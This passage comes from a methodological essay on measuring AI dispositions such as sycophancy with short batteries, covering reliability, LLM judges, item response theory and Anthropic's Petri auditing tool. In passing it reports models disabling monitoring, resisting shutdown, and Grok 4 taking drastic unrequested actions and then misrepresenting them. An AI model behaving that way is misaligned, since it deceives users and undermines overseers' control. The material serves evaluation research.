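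Unreliability alone could therefore explain at most about half of the gap between perfect agreement and the observed correlation of 0.09. It is unlikely to have hidden a moderate relation, because even with a reliability of 0.26, the top of the interval corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.35. The judges' ratings, which covered every request for every model, support this conclusion, since their average correlation with self-report was only 0.13. The evidence on single scales is less conclusive. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70, which is compatible with both no relation and perfect agreement.

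Contreras also repeated the analysis using only the four requests written for each scale, which is close to what a short battery would do. The correlation with self-report changed from −0.14 to 0.35 for guardedness and from 0.18 to −0.42 for responsiveness, where the estimated reliability of the human ratings was −0.01. An evaluator with only these four requests might have concluded that models which call themselves responsive are the least responsive. Contreras treats the result only as a hypothesis. It does not show that four requests are always too few, because each model now had only six to nine ratings on average. More ratings of the same responses might have produced a usable ranking on those four requests, though not necessarily on others.

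The models' rankings depended on the form of the questions even when chance was negligible. Besides statements to rate, Contreras gave the models five multiple-choice scenarios for each of the 12 behaviours that the questionnaire originally covered, again with 30 runs. The rankings from statements and scenarios were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07 across the 12 behaviours. Low reliability from using only five scenarios per behaviour is unlikely to explain this. Five of Mischel and Peake's behaviours, at their observed correlation of 0.13, would have a reliability of 0.43. If the scenarios were only that reliable, a true correlation of 0.50 would still appear as about 0.3, well above the observed average.

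### Is sycophancy one disposition?

If flattery and giving in to false claims come from the same disposition, an item about either helps measure both. If they are separate, twenty items about flattery cannot show whether a model will defend a correct answer.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* studies language models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as a model processes text. For sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, the researchers averaged the activations separately for examples with and without the behaviour, and took the difference between the averages as the behaviour's direction. They then compared the directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

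In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations made the model agree with more false claims, but it praised users about as often as before. Adding the direction for praise mainly increased praise. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

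A developer could therefore reduce one behaviour without changing the other. Scores for the two could still correlate across models, despite their separate mechanisms, if the developers who train their models not to accept false claims also train them not to flatter.

The relevant evidence for a battery is how models' scores correlate across different kinds of situation. Syco-bench found only weak correlations between its four tests, although unreliable tests would also produce weak correlations. Ratings of a single conversation cannot settle the matter. If people rate how much the model flattered the user, how readily it agreed and how warmly it wrote, someone who dislikes the reply may give high ratings for all three, and an unusually gushing reply will also raise all three. Factor analysis of such ratings could easily find one general factor even if models that flatter poets are no more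 likely than others to accept incorrect arithmetic.

Until better data are available, it is safer to treat sycophancy as several dispositions that may share a weak common factor. A battery that reports one sycophancy score therefore needs several kinds of items. If a battery has room for only one kind, evaluators should name that kind in the report.

### The share due to particular reactions

The argument by analogy depends on how much of the stable difference between models comes from their general levels on a disposition and how much from their reactions to particular items. None of the studies discussed here reports this split for models' behaviour on a broad disposition, but several come close enough to suggest a range.

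Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured the second part directly, but for ratings of words. Ten open-weight models rated 107,083 words on 14 characteristics, such as how arousing or how masculine a word is, with five runs for every word. Every model rated every word, so the researchers could separate the variance due to the word itself, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, the model's particular reaction to the word, and chance. On average, differences between the words themselves accounted for 32.1% of the variance and models' particular reactions for 16.9%. The share for particular reactions ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In simulated data without such reactions, the same analysis attributed less than 0.04% of the variance to them.

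These reactions were also related across characteristics. A model's deviations on one characteristic were 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own deviations on the other thirteen than from another model's. For example, a model that rates certain words as unusually masculine may also rate them unusually in other ways. If the same is true of behaviour, a model's reaction to one item may extend to other items of the same kind, and adding more of them would do little to average it out.

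Word ratings are very different from measures of honesty or sycophancy. The remaining 51% of the variance also combines chance with the models' general tendencies, which a battery would try to measure. If the general tendencies accounted for as much variance as the particular reactions, ratings of different words would correlate at about 0.25 across models, and four words would have a reliability of 0.57. Kriegmair and Wulff call the general tendency a bias, but whether it is a bias or a disposition depends on the task. Rating every word as exciting may just reflect a preference for one end of the scale, but a model that praises every poem is sycophantic.

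Self-descriptions provide a second estimate. Contreras calculated alpha from each model's average over many runs, so the item scores contained little random variation. The published alphas imply inter-item correlations of 0.45 for verbosity to 0.59 for deference, so roughly 41–55% of the stable differences on an item were not shared with the rest of its scale. The comparable figure for HEXACO facets is 0.19/0.65, or 29%. On this rough comparison, models' self-descriptions are more item-specific than people's, even though Contreras had discarded 140 statements that did not fit a scale well. But the HEXACO facets are narrower, which makes their items more alike, and response bias may have raised the agreement between the models' items.

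The reliabilities in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* point to much more specificity. Its projections for more repeats and more instruments imply that the variance in how models reacted to particular instruments was about seven times the variance common to all instruments. But instruments can differ in format as well as content, so situations in a single format might agree better.

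For actual advice, the agreement rates in Taubenfeld and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly the total variance from stable differences between models, but not how it divides. In the situations that divided people most evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another about 91% of the time. If that rate were the same everywhere, run-to-run variance would be 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.08. Single answers from ten different models agreed about 83% of the time, so the variance between models on one situation is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Subtracting the run-to-run variance leaves about 0.06 for stable differences. The table shows the reliability of a battery for three ways of dividing this 0.06.

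| General level : particular reactions | 4 situations, 1 run | 4 situations, 20 runs | 20 situations, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

In the last row, where the division is the same as in Mischel and Peake's data, four situations rank models poorly even with 20 runs each. In the first row, four situations with a few runs each would be enough. The published agreement rates are consistent with all three rows, but they show that the models resembled one another far more than the people did, since the people were split almost evenly on these situations. A battery therefore has less variance of either kind to detect.

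The study by Taubenfeld and colleagues has most of the design needed to find the division, because every model answered every situation many times. Analysing their responses as Kriegmair and Wulff analysed word ratings would produce an estimate for four dispositions in advice. For sycophancy, an evaluator could write ten situations for each of the eight kinds that Ye and colleagues identified and run each situation three times on 30 models, which takes 240 calls per model. The user should be right, or the work should deserve praise, in about half of the situations, so that habitual agreement and habitual criticism are not mistaken for dispositions. The evaluator would also need to confirm that each model knows the correct answer when nobody is pressing it.

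The analysis would then separate a model's general level, its reaction to each kind of situation, its reaction to each single situation, and chance. The estimate for single situations would be fairly precise, because it draws on 2,400 combinations of model and situation. The variance of the general level would be much less certain, with a 95% interval running from at least 37% below the estimate to at least 81% above it for 30 unrelated models, and wider if the models are related. A judge that consistently misreads one model's style on certain situations would add to the apparent reactions, so people should score a sample of the answers.

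If such a study found an inter-item correlation of about 0.40, six situations would rank models with a reliability of 0.80, which would undermine the analogy with students' behaviour. If the correlation were 0.10, the same reliability would require 36 situations.

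## Errors from judges and prompt wording that more items do not remove

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that a judge's mistakes on one item are unrelated to its mistakes on the next. Suppose one judge model scores all 36 situations in a flattery test and mistakes a chatty tone for flattery. It will score a chatty model too high throughout, and the average will be as wrong after 36 situations as after four. The wording of the judge's instructions can also distort every score, for example by defining flattery as excessive warmth.

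Separating these errors takes several judges and more terms in the model of a single score:

score = mean + model + item + judge + model-by-item + model-by-judge + item-by-judge + remaining error

The judge term is a judge's general strictness or leniency. The model-by-judge term is its particular reaction to one model, such as a dislike of chattiness, and the item-by-judge term is unusual strictness on one item. If the same judges score every model on the same items, strictness shifts all the models equally and cancels out of the ranking, as do the item and item-by-judge terms. For n items and k judges, with each judge scoring each answer once, this leaves

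error variance in a ranking = V_model-by-item/n + V_model-by-judge/k + V_remaining/(n × k)

Random variation in a model's answer is part of the model-by-item term here, because all the judges read the same answer. Adding items shrinks the terms that contain n, but only adding judges shrinks the middle term. Prompt wording adds a similar term, which shrinks only when more wordings are used. When a score is compared with a fixed standard, the error must also include the terms that cancel when models are ranked, such as V_judge/k.

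### Confidence intervals that ignore the judge

The usual confidence interval reflects only the variation between items, so it narrows as items are added, while the judge's error stays the same size. The table shows this for a model that flatters 30% of the time, assuming that judges' errors about that model have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Items | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | "95%" intervals that contain the true rate |
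|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.9 | 23.5 | 94% |
| 25 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 91% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 59% |
| 2,500 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 28% |

The judge's error has little effect on a four-item scale, because the error from having so few items is much larger. It becomes a problem when an evaluator averages many short scales. If the judge errs in the same direction on all 60 dimensions of a 240-item battery, the interval around the overall score contains the true value only 68% of the time.

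Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With one judge and one wording, intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but at 2,000 only 78% of them contained the true value. The "true value" was the average over three judges and five wordings, so the result does not measure how far one combination differs from human opinion. Intervals based only on reruns of the same tasks are narrower still. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. They separated none after Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model.

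### Pilot studies and design studies

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, can help an evaluator find the main source of error before spending the whole budget. She first runs a pilot, called a *generalizability study*, in which several judges score the same answers, ideally under several wordings and more than once, and she estimates the variance of each term in the error formula. In a *design study*, she then puts these variances into the formula and changes the numbers of items, judges, wordings and repeats to see how much error each plan would leave.

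*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays correspond to the models being tested in an evaluation. Differences between essays on the same topic had a variance of 13,716. The variance was 4,048 for judges' general strictness, 3,471 for their particular reactions to individual essays, 1,877 for repeated markings, and 245 for judges being stricter on some topics than others. The table shows the reliability of an essay's score projected from these variances.

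| Design | Reliability for ranking essays | Reliability against a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One judge, five times | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Five judges, once each | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Calling one judge five times removes most of the chance variation in its scores but does not change its strictness or its particular reactions. Calling five judges once each reduces all three sources of error.

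Such projections have held up fairly well for language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) used pilots of ten runs to predict the reliability of longer series on three other datasets. The predictions were within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases and partly successful in the other two. That test covered only repeats, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* checked whether averaging two or three judges reduces their disagreement about systems in proportion to the number of judges. The observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value.

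A pilot with few judges can show that those judges disagree, but it gives a poor estimate of how much judges in general differ. If three judges are a random sample from a wider population, the 95% interval for the variance between judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times the estimate.

### Opposite results for a safety test and a knowledge test

Messing ran both stages on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, which gave 141 usable responses. Each prompt-response pair counted as one item. Three judge models rated the responses as safe or unsafe, using up to five wordings of the instructions and up to eight repeats. A second analysis used MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge and wording refers to the question put to the model. The table gives each source's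 share of the error variance of the average score.

| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.8% | 79.9% |
| Judges' general strictness | 43.8% | no judge |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% | no judge |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% | no judge |
| Wording | under 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Choice of model, and model-by-item | not estimated | 17.2% |

On AILuminate, the usual design uses one judge and one prompt wording. Using three of each on the same 141 items cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The best reallocation of the original budget, with fewer items and more judges, cut the error by only 9%, so most of the 49% reduction came from spending more.

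On MMLU, new questions were the best use of the first extra calls. At every budget, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design that Messing's method chose. Asking each question once worked well until the pool of 200 questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The chosen design then switched to new wordings, and at the largest budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

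The two tests need opposite divisions of effort between items and judging because their scores are uncertain for different reasons. Judges rated 94% of the AILuminate responses as safe and disagreed mainly about the rest, where the question was often whether a refusal was adequate. Adding more borderline responses would not settle how strict a judge should be. MMLU needs no judge, but its questions differ greatly in difficulty, so a small selection can easily be too hard or too easy. A sycophancy battery can contain both items scored on fact, such as whether a model agreed that 18 − 12 is 5, and items that require judgement, such as whether it overpraised a poem.

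The AILuminate shares do not carry over directly to a short scale because they describe an average over 141 items but only three judges, which reduces the error from items far more than the error from judges. With four items and the same judges, the item and item-by-judge variances would be about 35 times as large, and the share due to the judges' general strictness would fall from 43.8% to about 3%. Messing's statistical model also has no term for a judge's reaction to a particular AI model, so the result applies to the overall rate of safe responses, not to how reliably the judges would rank the four models.

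Wording had little overall effect on AILuminate because a change made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts largely cancelled out across the panel. Wording could still matter for an evaluator with one judge. On MMLU, the 2.7% share due to wording covers only four wordings that kept the answer format. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

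Averaging over judges and wordings also brought scores closer to human opinion. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, agreement with the human voter rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better one. Averaging also reduced how much developers could gain from noise. With one judge and one wording, a developer who submits 27 variants of a model and reports only the best can expect to gain 56 points on the site's Elo scale, a rating system from chess. With three judges and five wordings, the expected gain is 32 points.

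### Strictness, wording and the order of the models

Judges can differ widely in strictness while ordering answers about equally well. In Sunkavalli's data, the average marks of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. Every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the gap. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks as the standard, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Subtracting the judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then wrongly passed.

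A judge's strictness leaves a ranking unaffected only if the same judge scores every model. When Sunkavalli replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge, the same essays scored 133 points lower on average. An evaluator who tested one model before such an update and another after it would mistake the change of judge for a difference between the models. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes with a probability of at least 0.86.

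Changes to the test itself can also move every score without changing the order much. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural values of 20 models by asking them to choose between two defensible actions. They report that the models' order held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A short battery could therefore use a single role and language to rank models on such values, but not to measure how often they favour tradition. Larger changes of format are riskier, since Contreras found that rankings based on statements were unrelated to rankings based on scenarios. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

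A model judge that scores several dimensions in one call is also prone to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences every rating. Sunkavalli measured the correlations between judges' errors on five aspects of an essay. Scoring each aspect in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 but required five times as many calls.

### The limit with one judge

With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every term in the ranking error disappears except the judge's reactions to particular models. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, published in September 2026, derives the highest reliability that such a test can reach:

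limit = V_model / (V_model + V_model-by-judge)

The formula follows from standard generalizability theory, but the study also measured the limit. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks and a new set, screened to keep items on which systems differ. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one and a duplicate of another judge, so the table also gives results for the six current judges. The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three runs.

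| Items | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 (nine-judge data; six-judge data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25; 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7; 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2; 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2; 1 |

The six-judge figures are much less alarming and are the better guide for an evaluator choosing judges today, but they still concern differences between systems rather than models. On MT-Bench, prompt configurations accounted for 55.7% of the differences between systems, and the limit for telling models apart with nine judges was only 0.404.

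The number of items needed rises steeply as the target reliability nears the limit. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, the limit with one judge was 0.798, so no number of items was enough to reach 0.80. Reaching 0.75 took 77 items with one judge or 30 with two, and reaching 0.78 took 209 items with one judge or 30 with three.

Better instructions helped more than extra judges and needed no extra calls. On the same prompts, a general instruction to rate quality from 0 to 5 gave a limit of 0.623. MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and supply reference answers for some tasks, gave the limit of 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for 0.80 from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is still above every limit for 0–5 ratings in the table.

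When a judge chooses between two answers, their order can affect the choice. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage varied between systems, so it would not cancel out in a ranking. The evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries, moving from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

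### Why a reliability figure may not describe the judge

A coefficient computed from one judge's scores depends on how much the scored answers differ, just as a test's reliability depends on how much the tested models differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed this with short science answers whose correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a list of ten points. On 180 answers, its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522 and the correct verdicts had one of 0.523, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same coefficient. Both figures were low because an answer that included one point was only slightly more likely to include another. The average correlation between points was 0.098, which gives a predicted internal consistency of 0.52 for ten points under the Spearman–Brown formula.

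In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 when all the answers were equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% left the coefficient almost unchanged if the answers also varied more in quality.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests judges by introducing typing errors, line breaks and synonyms into the instructions, which does reveal something about the judge. Zhu criticises the paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unable to judge, because that figure depends on the spread of the answers.

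A judge's error rates against known answers are more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was clearly too lenient. Without known answers, the evaluator has to vary the judge or the wording to learn how much error each contributes.

### A second judge or a fifth item

Suppose that a battery has four items per dimension and one judge, and that calls to the judge and to the tested model cost the same. Each dimension then takes eight calls. A fifth item adds two calls, while a second judge for all four items adds four, so at equal cost the alternative to a second judge is two more items. The ranking errors are

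four items, two judges: V_model-by-item/4 + V_model-by-judge/2 + V_remaining/8

six items, one judge: V_model-by-item/6 + V_model-by-judge + V_remaining/6

The second judge gives the smaller error if

V_model-by-item < 6 × V_model-by-judge + V_remaining/2

If we ignore cost and the alternative is adding just a fifth item, the condition is easier to meet: V_model-by-item < 10 × V_model-by-judge + 1.5 × V_remaining.

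The nine-judge results in *Ask Which, Not How Good* imply values for these variances. For MT-Bench, they are about 0.286 for model-by-item, 0.029 for model-by-judge, 0.384 for the remainder and 0.044 for the differences between systems. For the screened items, they are, in the same order, 0.474, 0.155, 0.871 and 0.456. The table applies these values to a short scale.

| Design | Calls | Reliability, MT-Bench | Reliability, screened items |
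|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, one judge | 8 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Four items, two judges scoring two each | 8 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Five items, one judge | 10 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Six items, one judge | 12 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Four items, two judges scoring all four | 12 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the screened items, adding a second judge is clearly better than adding two more items. The screened items also resemble a sycophancy test more than MT-Bench does, since a third of the pool they came from contained false premises or plausible but unsafe requests. On MT-Bench, the two options are almost equal. If the model-by-judge variance fell to the level implied by the six current judges and the other variances stayed the same, adding two items would be slightly better.

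Dividing the items between two judges needs no extra calls, and on the screened items it helps about as much as adding a fifth item. Each item needs the same judge for every model, or differences in strictness between the judges will affect the ranking.

A second judge also reduces coverage. With 480 calls and four items per dimension, an evaluator could test 60 dimensions with one judge, but only 40 if two judges score every item. When an item has a checkable answer, both judge variances are close to zero, so the second judge adds almost nothing. The extra calls are best used on dimensions where a pilot shows that judges disagree, such as excessive praise.

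The second judge should also be a different model, preferably from another developer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that the same model reached through two providers produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct current models, so using both providers would be little better than running one twice. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them.

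## Getting more information from the same number of calls

Adding a second judge or a fifth item requires extra calls, but evaluators can also try to learn more from the calls they already make. They can choose items that separate models well, score one response on many dimensions, or use a model's results on one dimension to inform its score on another. Each of these methods works under some conditions, but each can also make a battery appear to cover more than it does.

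### Choosing items that separate models

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that predict how a test-taker with a certain level of a trait will do on a certain item. A common version describes each item with two numbers. Suppose an evaluator measures frankness, so that a response scores 1 if the model resists flattering the user. The chance of a 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

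Here θ is the model's level of frankness, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of being frank. Its *discrimination*, a, is how steeply that chance rises with θ near b. A message that nearly every model answers with praise has high difficulty. An item on which frank models do no better than flattering ones has a discrimination of zero.

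The item's *information* is how much one response helps to pin down θ:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item's information about a model's ability, θ, is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item that a model is almost certain to pass or fail adds little information. Because a is squared, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1 when the items' difficulty matches the model's ability.

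*Adaptive testing* uses this formula to choose each item in the light of the model's earlier responses. The table shows four invented items.

| The user asks for an opinion on | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clumsy sonnet | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | already used |
| a dull haiku | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| the business plan he has quit his job for | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
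| a page of gibberish | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The evaluator knows nothing about the model at first, so she assumes it is average and starts with the sonnet. If the model is frank, the best estimate of θ rises to 0.52, and the business plan becomes the most informative item. If the model gushes, the estimate falls to −0.52, and the gibberish comes next. If the model is frank about the sonnet but praises the business plan, the estimate becomes about 0.3. At that θ, the sonnet and the business plan together supply 1.55 units of information, whereas the haiku and the gibberish would have supplied 0.50.

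When used to measure a disposition, the method can cover too narrow a range of situations. It treats a model's particular reaction to an item as chance, and it favours items with high discrimination, which are the ones that agree most closely with the rest of the pool. If most of the pool is about verse, the chosen items will be too, and the small standard error will apply only to flattery about verse. Automatic item selection can therefore reproduce the attenuation paradox. Setting a quota for each kind of situation reduces the problem but gives up some of the information.

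The formula also discards items that every model passes. This doesn't affect the ranking of current models, but a discarded item could have detected the first model that helps a user poison a colleague.

### Where the advantage fades

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that sound risky, and tell the truth. The researchers collected one response per item from up to 192 models. They estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from three-quarters of the models, then checked how well a short test predicted the full-benchmark scores of the remaining quarter. They repeated this for 20 random splits.

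On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Error from random sampling falls roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the ten adaptive items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The paper also reports a saving of 97–99% from using ten items instead of a whole benchmark. Most of that saving comes from running a shorter test, which random selection would also allow, with somewhat more error.

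Results also vary widely between benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks, using 29 to 82 models for each. They measured how many items the short test needed for its ranking of ten held-out models to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. The last column gives the spread of the items' discrimination, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

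| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation for as many random items | Spread of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

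AIR-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts across 314 categories of risk, compresses best. Even on this benchmark, random selection does nearly as well as the adaptive test by about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items. The adaptive test soon uses them up, while a larger random sample is likely to include some of them by chance.

One suggested rule of thumb is that adaptive testing helps when items vary widely in discrimination, because choosing carefully is pointless if all the items are equally good. The rule has exceptions. SimpleSafety has the smallest spread in discrimination and still benefits, whereas on SafetyBench random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items and adaptive testing had not reached that level with 3,000. One possible reason is that only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 items,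 although WMDP had equally few models and did not fail in this way.

The two studies also disagree about HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear gain on it and two other benchmarks, but Spagliardi and colleagues found none on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more than twice as many models and measured error in the score, while Spagliardi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings. An evaluator should therefore test for the gain on her own items before relying on it.

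The gain is largest when there are few items, which is encouraging for a short battery. But each dimension needs a pool of items whose discrimination is already known.

### The cost of knowing which items are good

Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, write the total number of calls for testing m models as

calls = k × m + ℓ × N

where k is the length of the short test, N is the number of items in the pool and ℓ is the number of calls spent on each item beforehand. If 144 models calibrate HarmBench's 296 usable items, the second term is about 43,000 calls. Compared with running the full benchmark, a ten-item test then pays for itself after about 150 new models. Compared with 23 random items, the most that ten adaptive items replaced above, it would take about 3,300. Calibration makes sense when somebody has already published the responses, or when many developers share the cost.

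Estimates from few models are also unstable. An item can look highly discriminating because it split the calibration models neatly by chance, and an adaptive test selects such items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into halves, took the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, and found that these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised this figure to 68%.

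The models change too. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe an item only in relation to the tested models. Next year's models may all pass the items that separated this year's. Neither study tests this properly, because random splits leave models closely related to the held-out ones in the calibration set. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, note that when new models differ greatly from past ones, the advantage of selecting items by past results may shrink until random sampling is competitive.

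Adaptive testing gives each model different items, so differences in item difficulty no longer cancel when two models are compared. Calibrated difficulty estimates are needed to correct for these differences, and any error in the estimates carries over into the comparison. A fixed short test avoids this problem and usually loses little accuracy. On AIR-Bench, the best fixed selection of six items reached a correlation of 0.89, against 0.91 for the adaptive test.

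An evaluator who has no past results for new items can choose them by content instead. Bean and colleagues had a language model rate how much each benchmark question demanded of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, then selected a varied subset. Using 0.5% of the questions from six ability benchmarks, they predicted scores on the full benchmarks with an average error of 2.9 percentage points. To test a disposition, an evaluator can similarly spread the items over different kinds of situation, such as the eight kinds of sycophancy that Ye and colleagues identified. Ling and colleagues warn that items with very different wording may still test the same thing.

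### Scoring one transcript on many dimensions

A battery can also get more information from each response by scoring it on several dimensions. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, takes this furthest. An auditor model reads a short description of a scenario, invents the details, and plays the user and any tools in a long conversation with the model being tested. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and resisting shutdown. Adding a dimension takes only a few more lines in the judge's instructions, whereas a separate set of conversations for each dimension would mean running 36 times as many.

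Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) ran 111 scenarios with five auditors, producing 555 transcripts for each tested model. Five judges scored every transcript, so each model had 2,775 scores per dimension. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, making 181, but used two auditors and three judges, which gave each model 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per dimension.

Despite the large numbers, most scenarios contribute little to any one dimension. In one, the auditor plays a patient who believes that his doctor is poisoning him through a drip. The transcript may show whether the model encourages delusions, but the model has no monitoring tool to disable and no instructions to subvert. It will almost always get the lowest score on dimensions that measure these behaviors, regardless of how it would have behaved if given the chance.

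Suppose that only 10 of the 111 scenarios could lead a model to disable monitoring, and model A does so in 50% of them and model B in 30%. Averaged over all 111 scenarios, their scores are 4.5% and 2.7%. The 101 irrelevant scenarios shrink the difference and its standard error in the same proportion, so the comparison is as precise as one based on the 10 relevant scenarios alone. The difference is 0.93 standard errors, far too small to establish which model is worse.

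This holds only if the judge never reports the behaviour in scenarios where it could not occur. If the judge wrongly reports a disabled monitor in 2% of the irrelevant transcripts, the comparison includes chance errors from 101 scenarios, and the same difference falls to 0.68 standard errors. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest available judge because a weaker one can add enough noise to hide real differences between models.

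The example also shows why the scores mean little in absolute terms. With 20 relevant scenarios instead of 10, both scores would double without any change in the models. Anthropic describes the share of scenarios that could elicit a behaviour as largely arbitrary. An evaluator could remove much of this problem by marking which dimensions each scenario can test, averaging each dimension's score over only the scenarios that can test it, and publishing the number of those scenarios beside the score. A scenario that unexpectedly provokes another behaviour would still be worth reading, but it would not count towards that behaviour's average.

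### Scores that share a transcript

Thirty-six scores from one conversation are correlated, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent scores would. Anthropic found that xAI's Grok 4 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. One such episode raises the scores for both unprompted initiative and user deception. Errors can also affect many scores at once. A careless turn by the auditor can derail a whole conversation, and the halo effect can bias all of a judge's scores for it.

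Shared errors make dimensions look more closely related than they are. For two dimensions with reliabilities R₁ and R₂,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂) + error correlation × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

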